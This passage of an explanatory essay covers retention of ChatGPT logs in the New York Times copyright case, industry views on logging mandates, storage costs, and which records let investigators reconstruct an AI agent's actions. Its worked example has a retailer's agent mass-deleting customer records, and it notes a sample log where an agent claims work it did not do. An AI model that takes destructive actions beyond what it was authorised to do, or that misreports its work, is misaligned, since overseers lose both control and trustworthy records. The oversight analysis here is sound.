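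Some users also objected. One asked to join the case, arguing that the publishers were intruding on the privacy of people with no stake in it, but Wang denied the request on procedural grounds. At a hearing on 27 May, she repeated that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also endorsed an OpenAI proposal to use sampling to test whether the deleted chats differed from the retained ones.

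OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who could overturn the magistrate's order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein let the order stand on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Under that standard of review, he did not have to find that the inference was correct.

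The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had negotiated. OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The document gives no reason for the exception, but it was probably privacy law, since the GDPR's exemption for legal obligations covers only those under EU and national law. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to some 90 web domains listed by the plaintiffs, most of them apparently news sites. This duty is far narrower than the one it replaced and affects almost no private individuals.

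### Twenty million conversations

A separate dispute concerned chats OpenAI had kept in the normal way. The plaintiffs filed a motion for a sample in July 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI says they had first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. According to the National Law Review (2026), OpenAI proposed 20 million anonymised conversations but then wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work.

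Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI's chief information security officer protested in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that this would expose tens of millions of highly personal conversations to the newspaper's lawyers and consultants. OpenAI had offered to search the sample for article text and to supply summary data on how people used ChatGPT, but the Times had refused both. If the plaintiffs' implied rate held in this sample, at most about 1,200 of the 20 million conversations would bear on their claims.

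The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence. OpenAI was removing names, passwords and other identifying details, and the lawyers who saw the chats could not publish them. But a detailed account of somebody's illness or marriage can identify them without a name, so a Times spokesperson went too far in telling Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*).

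The plaintiffs had the better argument on relevance. OpenAI's defence is that its copying was fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the newspapers. Conversations without any article text are evidence of what people use ChatGPT for, and a search run by OpenAI would have left them out. Anthropic's agreement to produce five million conversations in another case also counted against OpenAI.

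Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI says it complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

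The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. It therefore contained nothing that the preservation order had saved. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not be giving the saved material to the Times or the court "at this time". The order had overridden the choices of everyone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation over several months, but the main body of evidence in the case did not come from the chats it saved.

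### The dispute in 2026

The plaintiffs soon also demanded sanctions and the retrieval of potentially millions of deleted chats (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and produce them. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these collections as recently discovered. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, so they may show copying that later logs would not. Wang also found that the employee OpenAI put forward to testify was not properly prepared, in a ruling quoted by the AI copyright blog Chat GPT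 Is Eating the World (2026).

On 9 July the publishers filed a full motion for sanctions. The News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI misdescribed collections of logs that it had already de-identified and could search, and so pushed them and the court into accepting the sample of 20 million. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, according to the CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). An earlier letter, reported in MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, had accused OpenAI of compressing tens of billions of logs into an unsearchable form. If so, the compression did little to protect users, because the compressed conversations still exist and could be stolen.

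OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the wider copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on 2 November.

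Whichever side is right about the sanctions, the dispute shows a weakness in relying on a company's deletion policy. The plaintiffs spent two years arguing about what OpenAI held and could search. They had to learn most of it from OpenAI, and a user who presses "delete" knows even less than they did about what the company keeps.

### Evidence for the people harmed

The main objection to the privacy case is that deletion also destroys evidence that people harmed by a chatbot may need. If a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions or recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the conversation may be the only direct record of what it told them. A company that erases its logs after thirty days in practice limits the time in which anyone can prove a claim against it, and it can cite its users' privacy as the reason.

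Privacy advocates respond partly by questioning why OpenAI held so much data in the first place. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data, and that minimising data includes keeping it no longer than necessary. His criticism applies to OpenAI as much as to the Times. It also implies that the possible needs of a few claimants cannot justify storing everybody's conversations, just as occasional burglaries do not justify a camera in every home. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a burglar, can decide how long to keep records that may be evidence against it.

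Another option is to let users decide. They can save or export a conversation they want as evidence, or delete it if they want it gone. The parents who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide had found his chats on his phone. But people do not always know at the time that a conversation is harming them, and those most ashamed of what they wrote may be the first to delete it. When someone other than the user is injured, the user may have a strong reason to delete the conversation. An exported copy is also weaker evidence when the company has no original to compare it with.

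A targeted hold is more promising. Once a user complains or a lawyer writes, the company can stop deletion for the accounts concerned without changing deletion for everyone else. The September 2025 agreement did this for the listed domains, which shows that OpenAI could do it. But such a hold preserves only what still exists, so it would not help the customer who complains on day 45.

Companies could also delete most conversations but keep those that look dangerous. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even its staff cannot read them. Automated systems would pass only serious risks, such as threats to life, to a small team of reviewers. This would protect the privacy of far more people than a general recorder would. But it would preserve a harmful conversation only if the software detected the harm, and the cases that most need investigating include those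 that nobody anticipated. Companies might be able to keep conversations longer if they removed identities before storage, but Sidhu and colleagues, who want companies to preserve the context of incidents, accept that privacy concerns would remain.

The privacy case for quick deletion is strongest when a person is talking to a chatbot, because the person who shared the private information is usually also the one who might need the conversation as evidence. The case is weaker for agents that act on other people's records. The retailer's customers never typed anything into the agent, so they have no "delete" button for the agent's copy of their addresses, and no transcript of their own if the agent deletes their accounts.

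## The case for letting each company decide what to record

A compulsory recorder and a strict deletion deadline are both rules that legislators would set for every company. Much of the industry would rather let each company choose for itself. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, asked how to secure AI agents and received more than 80 substantive replies. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise the replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and report that trade associations want any guidance to be voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive.

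The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, gave NIST the fullest version of the argument. CCIA (2026) describes AI as "a family of related but distinct technologies" and warns that a rule designed for one of them can do harm if applied to another. It wants government to define the required safety outcomes and let companies choose the methods. TechNet, another trade association, opposed "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

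An investigator looking into software that scores card payments for fraud needs logs of the transaction data, the score and the threshold for blocking a payment, while one looking into the retailer's agent needs logs of the context and the tool calls. A list of fields that suited both systems would either be very short or leave many fields blank.

Required lists of what to record also become outdated. A rule written in early 2023, when most people used language models through a chat window, would probably have required companies to record prompts and responses but not tool calls, permissions or approvals. In Europe, the law has come before the technical standards that should explain it. DIGITALEUROPE, a European industry association, asked lawmakers in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements, partly because standards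 and guidance were missing.

The US National Archives similarly sees no "one size fits all" way for agencies to preserve AI material, according to Graham (2026) in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt or an audit trail may be a federal record, depending on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision.

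None of this rules out a mandate. The AI Act's general logging rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and lists the purposes logs must serve without specifying which fields to record. CCIA points to aviation's move towards performance-based rules, but the announcement it cites concerns recreational flying, and the rules for airliners' data recorders remain highly prescriptive.

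### Secrets in the log

An agent's log may contain a system prompt that took months to refine, descriptions of internal tools, and a history of which checks stopped which attacks. Competitors would like to see the prompt and the tool descriptions, and attackers would like to see the history. CCIA warns that mandatory public disclosures could become a roadmap for attackers. *Omnibus for the digital acquis*, a German industry paper on EU data law, objects that transparency duties already force companies to reveal trade secrets.

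Both complaints are about disclosure, and a law can require a company to keep a log without requiring anyone to publish it. Airlines have recorded cockpits on those terms for decades. The objection still has some force, because secrets in a log can be stolen or subpoenaed just as users' conversations can. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 as part of an investigation of incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

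### What recording costs

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a day and each run produces two million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At about 4 bytes a token, each run takes 8 megabytes of storage, a day's runs take 8 terabytes, and 180 days' runs take 1.44 petabytes before compression. This is a heavy workload, since *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes long tasks as exceeding 100,000 tokens, a twentieth of the length of each run here.

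Amazon's standard cloud storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes, falling to $0.021 above 500 terabytes, according to Jon Toor of the storage vendor Cloudian. At those rates, storing 1.44 petabytes costs about $31,000 a month, or a tenth of a cent per run for the whole 180 days. Amazon's cheapest archive, at about a tenth of a cent per gigabyte per month, would cost roughly $1,400 a month. But Amazon charges for at least 180 days of archive storage and bills an extra 40 kilobytes for each stored object, so a company would have to bundle small runs together. Retrieval typically takes 12 to 48 hours, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for an engineer dealing with a live fault.

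Careless design can make the bill much larger. An agent that retains its whole trajectory sends it to the model again with every request, so the context keeps growing, as *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains. If each of 100 steps adds 20,000 tokens, the first context holds 20,000 tokens, the second 40,000 and the last two million. A logger that saves every context whole stores

20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,000 × 5,050 = 101 million tokens.

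A logger that saves only the additions stores 2 million. An investigator can rebuild any of the hundred contexts by joining the additions in order, as long as the logger also records each time the scaffold trims or summarises earlier material. For a run of *n* steps that each add the same amount, saving the full context at every step stores (*n* + 1)/2 times as much, a ratio that grows with the length of the run.

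Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured this in eight frameworks, the ready-made software on which companies build agents. They had agents read a 2-kilobyte status file 200 times. LangGraph, which saved the full history at every step, left 323 megabytes on disk. Frameworks that limited what they saved each round left 1.4 to 36.4 megabytes. The researchers then stored each repeated block once and replaced the copies with references. In a separate set of tests, this cut the stored data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and every file they restored passed their checks. But the method complicates deletion, because a company erasing one customer's run must first check whether other runs share its blocks.

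Images take more storage than text. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports, as an order of magnitude, that one agent's 12,000-step run in the video game Minecraft produced 720 megabytes of full-resolution frames and a 313-kilobyte text index. The table shows what each alternative would cost a company with a million runs a day and a 180-day retention period, at list prices and before compression. The video row assumes a modest bitrate of one megabit per second.

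| What the company stores | Per run | Total held | Standard storage, per month | Archive storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, additions only | 8 MB | 1.44 PB | $31,000 | $1,400 |
| Text, whole context at each of 100 steps | 404 MB | 72.7 PB | $1.5 million | $72,000 |
| Full-resolution frames, as in the Minecraft run | 720 MB | 129.6 PB | $2.7 million | $128,000 |
| Eight hours of screen video | 3.6 GB | 648 PB | $13.6 million | $642,000 |

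Database snapshots can be even larger. If the retailer's database holds 50 gigabytes, copying it before each of 100 steps in a single night produces 5 terabytes of data, which costs $115 a month to store. Saving only the rows the agent is about to change would be far cheaper. At a kilobyte each, the 40,000 deleted customer records would take up 40 megabytes.

Storage hardware is also getting more expensive. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives and solid-state drives have both doubled in price, and *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports increases of up to 40 per cent on one supplier's disk-based systems. Storage is still a small part of what an agent costs. Keeping 720 megabytes for six months costs about ten cents at Amazon's standard rate, while one run of the Minecraft study's hardest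 task cost between $108 and $969 in model use.

Cost is therefore a weak reason not to keep text, though a fair one not to record video of everything. Yu and colleagues worry less about the price of disks than about the obligations that come with stored data. They found that one task in a working system for quoting supply-chain prices had left 131 megabytes of data, of which only 2.6 megabytes was the finished work. The company has to secure all 131 megabytes, search them if a court asks and eventually delete them.

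### Keeping only some of the runs

Companies can cut both the bill and the obligations by keeping only a random sample of runs. A 1 per cent sample is enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs. If a fault affects 300 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But the retailer's agent deleted the customer records in a single run, and a 1 per cent sample would have had a 1 in 100 chance of including it.

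Engineers can instead decide whether to keep a run's record after the run has finished, a method known as tail sampling. They can then keep the runs that ended in an error or took unusually long. These criteria would probably have missed the retailer's case too, since every command succeeded. A rule based on what the agent did would work better. The retailer could keep a full record of any run that deletes data or spends money, and sample the rest.

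Choosing which parts of a run to keep is harder. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that most of a long trajectory is irrelevant to any given failure, but nobody knows which part is relevant until the failure has happened. A company can afford to keep everything for a few weeks and delete parts of it later, but this works only if somebody notices the harm within those weeks.

### What companies record when nobody makes them

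Companies say, with some justification, that they already need good records to run and repair their products. CCIA accepts that effective systems must "comprehensively log agents' reasoning and actions" so that operators can undo mistakes. According to Kotz, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry coalitions, on cybersecurity and digital identity, told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility, which requires "durable logging".

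Tests of eight frameworks give some support to this case. Yu and colleagues set up each framework to save sessions as its documentation describes. Six saved enough to rebuild the exact conversation history behind all 194 model calls in a test, though a separate log had to supply the boundaries between calls. CrewAI saved data but did not separate one call from the next, and SmolAgents saved nothing. Only two frameworks stored the system prompt with the history. Most of the others left it in the program's code, which an engineer might have edited before an investigator asked to see the prompt.

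Logs tend to omit information that an investigator would need. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but much less often record reasoning or permissions. These are research tools, so commercial practice may differ. Timings help an engineer work out why an agent is slow, but an investigator needs the permissions to find out whether anybody authorised a deletion, and a company can run its product for years without recording them. The survey also cites a Deloitte report in which 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21 per cent had a mature way of governing them.

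### Why a company might prefer a thinner log

A detailed log helps a company find and repair a fault, but it can also help someone sue the company over that fault. Suppose a full log would save a retailer $50,000 a year in engineers' time but raise its chance of losing a $2 million claim by ten percentage points. The log would add $200,000 to the retailer's expected damages. The retailer is therefore better off without it, and the customers who cannot prove their case bear the loss.

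Logs can also clear a company. If the retailer's records show that the developer changed the model without warning, blame may shift to the developer. Companies that trust their own conduct therefore have a reason to keep good records. However, investigators most need records from companies that doubt their own conduct, and those companies have a reason not to keep them.

Timing makes this worse because engineers repair most faults within days or weeks, so a company that deletes its logs early loses little of their benefit. A company that never recorded the reasoning text is safer still, because it has destroyed nothing. Government agencies face a similar temptation. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which create no records of their dealings with AI insulate their decisions from oversight. This argument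 is about incentives and does not measure how many agencies or companies keep fewer records for this reason, and a company with such a motive would be unlikely to write it down.

### Whether the market rewards good records

Those who favour company choice reply that other pressures encourage companies to keep logs. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits, and governments and insurers to use it in purchasing and underwriting. A company without logs would then look careless in court and pay more for insurance. Prosecutors may add to the pressure. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the US Justice Department's December 2026 guidance mandates no recordkeeping method but directs prosecutors to ask whether choosing zero data retention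 was reasonable.

The insurance argument is a prediction, and it depends on having a standard to measure companies against. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several organisations told NIST that logging standards were underdeveloped. They also think voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, which weakens the argument that a voluntary standard would preserve flexibility. If courts and insurers all apply one, companies will lose much of their choice without a legislature having weighed the costs. This might affect small firms most. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST against assuming that every company has the capacity of a large cloud provider, though Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt the danger is serious yet.

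Buyers can ask for better logs, but they need a way to compare agents, and the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed do not report what records an agent keeps. In Yu and colleagues' own main test, LangGraph and SmolAgents both answered every question correctly, so their scores did not show that one kept a complete history and the other none. Across 108 sets of results the team examined from SWE-bench Verified, a public test of coding agents, the exported trajectories varied in size by a factor of 1,617, with no detectable link to how many problems the agents solved. Certification could fill the gap. BBB National Programs, a US non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes, has offered to develop a voluntary certification scheme alongside shared requirements for audit logging. This would help the retailer choose a supplier, but it would do less for the retailer's customers, who have no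 say in which agent reads their records.

CCIA prefers rules that specify outcomes rather than methods, and a rule of that kind could meet most of the industry's objections. An independent tester could pick ten past runs in which an agent deleted data or moved money, and ask the company to show what the model had received and done at a chosen step. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on the frameworks, so it is practical, at least for conversation history. The company could choose its own format, compress the records as it liked and keep its prompts out of public view. The rule would also need a minimum retention period, because the company would still have a strong incentive to delete records early.

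## Which records allow an agent's actions to be reconstructed

A tester might ask the retailer to show what the model had received when its agent deleted 40,000 customers at 02:14, and what it did next. The retailer can answer only if somebody decided months earlier what to record at each point in a run. In their November 2026 survey of research on agent logs, Wang and colleagues warn that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that a system did not capture while it ran.

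### One run from request to result

The record should begin with the employee's exact request and who made it. An investigator also needs to know under what authority the request was carried out, including whether the agent used the employee's login or its own account. Pustozerova and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper lists what to document after a security incident, recommend documenting the identity behind every tool call, because an agent's own account may have different rights from the employee's. If the agent could delete customer records but the employee could not, the retailer's permissions are at fault as well as its agent.

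The configuration record needs both the model name a company requested and the version that answered, because it often requests a model by a general name and the developer chooses the version. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a logging format with a field for each. With only the requested name, the company cannot tell whether the model changed between its last good run and the bad one.

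The model's context at each step is the most valuable record and the easiest to lose. Keeping the system prompt and the query results in separate files helps only if the log also shows how the scaffold combined them. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a research framework that saves both the complete context before each model call and the request sent to the developer, because scaffold extensions can act between those two points.

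Many agents also keep notes from earlier sessions in a memory, and the scaffold inserts some of them into the context. In 3,000 trials, Hagar had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, always with the same search results for a given question. A short note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. An investigator who had only the question and the search results could not have explained the difference.

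The log should show which notes the scaffold selected from the agent's memory, what text it inserted into the agent's context, and what the agent wrote back to memory. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number for outside data if one exists, but want a full copy of any memory the agent can edit. A false note can mislead the agent months later, when the company may have deleted the log of the run in which the agent wrote it.

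The log should store the agent's reasoning text beside the output that followed it. The reasoning may not be truthful, but it can point to a misreading that the investigator can check against the context. For each tool call, the log should include the tool's version, the exact arguments, the full result and any error. Agents that operate a web browser require more detailed records, because a raw log may show only a click at certain coordinates. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the "semantic gap". To close it, the scaffold has to record what the agent clicked, such as a button labelled "Approve".

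A log should record what an agent could do separately from what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the tools available from the tools used, and the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent had at the time. For each approval, the log should show who gave it, when, and what that person saw. Someone who clicked "yes" to "Clean up inactive records?" approved something different from someone who saw the query and the number of customers. The log should also include an entry for each check that did not block an action. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the check passed the action, failed to run or never existed.

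An agent may delegate part of its task to a second agent, which often receives only an instruction and not the original request. The log has to include that instruction, the permissions granted with it and a link between the two runs.

Finally, the retailer needs the state of the database before and after each change, because a "success" message confirms that a command ran, but not that it had the intended effect. The retailer can restore data from a copy of the affected rows, but not from a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which only proves that the file changed. The earlier storage estimates suggest that keeping these copies costs very little.

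### Traces and spans

Engineers commonly link such records using traces and spans. A trace covers all the work that one request sets off, and a span is one timed operation within it. Each span has its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Monitoring software uses these identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree, even if they arrive out of order from several machines.

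OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, publishes conventions for naming the spans of generative AI systems. In the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the top span is called `invoke_agent`. Below it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. If the retailer's agent had delegated the clean-up to a second agent, part of the tree might look like this:

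```
invoke_agent   customer-admin        18:02:10 to 03:40:02
|-- chat
|-- execute_tool   merge_duplicates
|-- invoke_agent   record-cleaner    02:13:02 to 02:14:40
|   |-- execute_tool   describe_table
|   |-- chat
|   `-- execute_tool   run_sql
`-- chat
```

The tree shows which operations ran inside which others, but not always what caused them. The deletion (`run_sql`) and the model call that requested it are both directly under the second agent. To connect them, an investigator needs the identifier that links a tool call to the model output requesting it. The order of events is an unreliable way to match them when an agent runs several tools at once.

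The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release there (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). One recent version renamed the field for the company supplying the model, and later ones added details of tool calls, a span for retrieving documents and a field for reasoning tokens (Greptime, 2026). Existing logging software is meant to keep producing the older format unless its user opts into the new one, so two logs from the same week may use different names for the same fact.

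The larger problem for investigators is that the conventions make few fields mandatory. The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* published before the move always requires only two fields on an agent's span: the operation type and the model supplier's name. The supplier's name can be wrong, because some services pass requests on to another company's model. Software should add the requested model and the conversation identifier when it has them, and the conventions recommend recording the model that answered and the sampling settings.

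Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording prompts, outputs and system instructions is opt-in, and software may let users filter or shorten them. This is sensible because such text is often long and likely to contain personal data. But it means a trace can fully follow the conventions without including any of the text the agent read. The retailer's trace, for example, might show that the second agent made one model call of 14,000 tokens and then ran a database tool for two seconds.

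### A log organised around the outcome

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, take the opposite default and want a session log to be as complete as the scaffold can make it, with prompts, reasoning text, replies, and tool calls with their arguments and results. The log is an ordered list of events. Each tool call produces one event before it runs and another after it finishes, and the two share an identifier. A separate signed statement links the sessions to the outcome they affected, such as a change to a program or a support ticket, so an investigator can start from the harm and work back to the session. This suits the retailer's case, in which a clerk found an account missing and did not know which run to look for.

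| Record | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | *Agentic process evidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model read | Opt-in | Prompts and tool results, but no field for the assembled context |
| Model requested and model used | Included when available; recommended | Both optional |
| Sampling settings | Recommended | No dedicated field |
| Order and links | Tree of spans | List of events, with an optional link to a parent session |
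| Permissions | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Human approval | No dedicated field | Names of reviewers, for the whole process |
| State before and after | No dedicated field | File hashes in the sample log |
| Link from the harm to the run | None | Main purpose of the format |

The JFrog format requires less than its description suggests. A valid session log needs only an identifier, the scaffold's name and version, and at least one event with a type and a time. In the filled-in sample, the agent asks to read the company's development guidelines, but no result follows, so the log does not show whether the agent received them. Kainan and Hershman say their system should be able to show whether an agent had seen the context it needed.

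The same sample shows why state outside the agent is worth recording. The agent reports that it added code to a file, but the hash recorded after the write is the SHA-256 value for an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder, since the example is invented and the paper reports no working deployment. In a real log, an investigator would know from the mismatch that the agent had described work it had not done.

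### A sample log for the deleted customers

The log below combines the strengths of both formats. Each event lists the event that led to it as its parent, so the deletion can be traced to the model output containing the request.

| No. | Parent | Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 18:02:10 | Request | "Tidy up the customer database before the spring mailing", from employee 114, marketing |
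| 2 | 1 | 18:02:11 | Configuration | System prompt 17; model requested "large"; model used "large-0210"; account "agent-crm" |
| 3 | 1 | 02:13:02 | Delegation | Second agent receives "Remove inactive customers" |
| 4 | 3 | 02:13:05 | Memory read | Note 12, from a run in January: "No last order means inactive" |
| 5 | 3 | 02:13:09 | Tool result | Description of the customer table; scaffold cut it from 3,100 to 2,000 characters and saved the rest |
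| 6 | 3 | 02:13:31 | Model output | "These customers have no last order, so they are inactive"; requests tool call 88 |
| 7 | 6 | 02:13:58 | Permission check | Rule 4 lets "agent-crm" delete live records without approval |
| 8 | 6 | 02:14:00 | Tool call 88 | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order IS NULL`; copy of the affected rows in file 31 |
| 9 | 8 | 02:14:02 | Tool result | 40,000 rows deleted |

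Removing one field at a time shows what each contributes.

| Field removed | What the investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Employee's identity (1) | Whether the person who gave the order had authority over customer records |
| Model used (2) | Whether the developer had changed the model since the last good run |
| Parent of the delegation (3) | Who turned "tidy up" into "remove" |
| Memory note (4) | Where the agent got the idea that a blank means an inactive customer |
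| Mark showing the cut (5) | Whether the agent ignored the explanation of the blanks or never received it |
| Reasoning text (6) | Whether the agent gave any sign of doubting its reading of the blanks |
| Permission check (7) | Whether a safeguard failed or nobody had set one up |
| Arguments of the call (8) | Which condition selected these customers |
| Copy of the rows (8) | What the records contained, including any instruction hidden in a notes field |
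| Result of the call (9) | Whether the agent had any way of knowing how many customers it had deleted |

Other systems can fill some of these gaps. The database server's own log would probably supply the command and the row count, and last night's backup would hold most of the rows. But only the scaffold could have recorded which memory note it inserted and where it cut the table description. A company that cannot record everything should start with the information that no other system records.

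The few characters that mark the cut let the retailer see that its own scaffold removed the sentence explaining the blanks. Otherwise, the model would appear to have received the full description and misread it, and the retailer might spend weeks complaining to the developer about a fault in its own scaffold.

Wang and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers withhold one type of record at a time and measure which analyses fail. The results would help separate essential records from redundant ones. A company could then justify each field it keeps, which matters for privacy as well as cost. The survey treats the minimum set of records as an open problem, and that set will differ by purpose.

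### Finding the faulty step

Even with a complete log, an investigator still has to find where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People then marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The models read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the section thought to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

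Those models date from early 2025, and current ones should do better. But in a long run, an early mistake can still change form many times before anyone sees harm. Wang and colleagues review sixteen studies of failure diagnosis, most of them attempts to narrow the search for the cause. One method scores each step by its place in the sequence and its dependence on other agents, while another compares repeated runs of the same task to see which actions tend to accompany failure. Wang and colleagues warn that shortening the log first may discard the decisive part.

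A more basic difficulty is that more than one step may be at fault. In the retailer's case, a better table description, a more careful delegation or a required approval would probably each have prevented the deletion. The January memory note might be the earliest cause, but the agent wrote it in a different run, so Thursday's log would show only where the scaffold inserted it. Wang and colleagues want tests of these methods to allow several responsible steps when the evidence doesn't support a single one. They also note that a pattern in a log only suggests a cause, which engineers would have to test by replaying the run with the suspected step changed.

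### What current practice leaves out

Besides the thin recording of reasoning and permissions, the survey finds that logging tools capture model calls and tool calls well but record interactions between agents or between parts of a system less consistently. An investigator needs records from both ends of an exchange and a way to link them. In the retailer's log, the parent identifier on the delegation provides that link. Without it, the investigator could see that one agent sent an instruction and another received one, but not that it was the same instruction.

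Most of the logging methods in the survey also run inside the scaffold. They can record the agent's context and plans, but may miss what its commands do elsewhere. A smaller group runs outside the scaffold. AgentSight, for example, monitors the model's traffic at the point where the machine encrypts it, and monitors programs through the operating system. It can therefore detect effects that the scaffold did not report, but someone then has to match each effect to the right agent and step. Few methods combine the two approaches, although someone investigating a deletion needs to know both why the agent did it and what effect it had.

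Converting logs to a common format does not remove these problems, because two products may use the same label for different events. A file marked "deleted", for instance, might be gone in one system and in a recycle bin in the other.

Pustozerova and colleagues find that companies have no standard for turning their logs into a report of a security incident involving an agent. They propose a list of items, ranging from reasoning text to messages between agents, but leave open which should be compulsory and how much activity before and after an incident a company must log. They are also unsure how to document a failure caused by the interaction of several components that each worked as designed. The list is based on expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether it is sufficient on a set of real incidents.

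The experts want reports to cover the authentication tokens that agents use, because these show whose permissions an agent was using. But anyone who steals a log containing a working token can use that token too. A company can instead log a hash or reference number, which identifies the token but can't be used to gain access.

### Shortened context and hidden reasoning

Long runs outgrow a model's context window, so the scaffold drops older material or has a model summarise it. The employee might have added "leave the wholesale accounts alone", and a later summary might have omitted it. A log with only the original messages would then make the agent appear to have disobeyed an instruction it no longer had, while a log with only the summary would contain no trace of the instruction. The retailer needs both, along with a record of when the summary replaced the messages and which model and prompt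 produced it.

Reasoning text is often hard to record because the developer withholds it. Some developers return only a summary or nothing, either to protect their methods or to avoid publishing unfiltered text. The retailer can then record only what it receives, such as the summary and the number of reasoning tokens. It should also keep the developer's identifier for each response, as OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend, so that an investigator can request the exact text if the developer still has it.

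Software can also try to reconstruct missing reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, Watson, and stress that its results are inferences. Anyone who adds these results to a log should label them as inferences, or an investigator may mistake a plausible guess for something the agent wrote.

### Agents on a user's own machine

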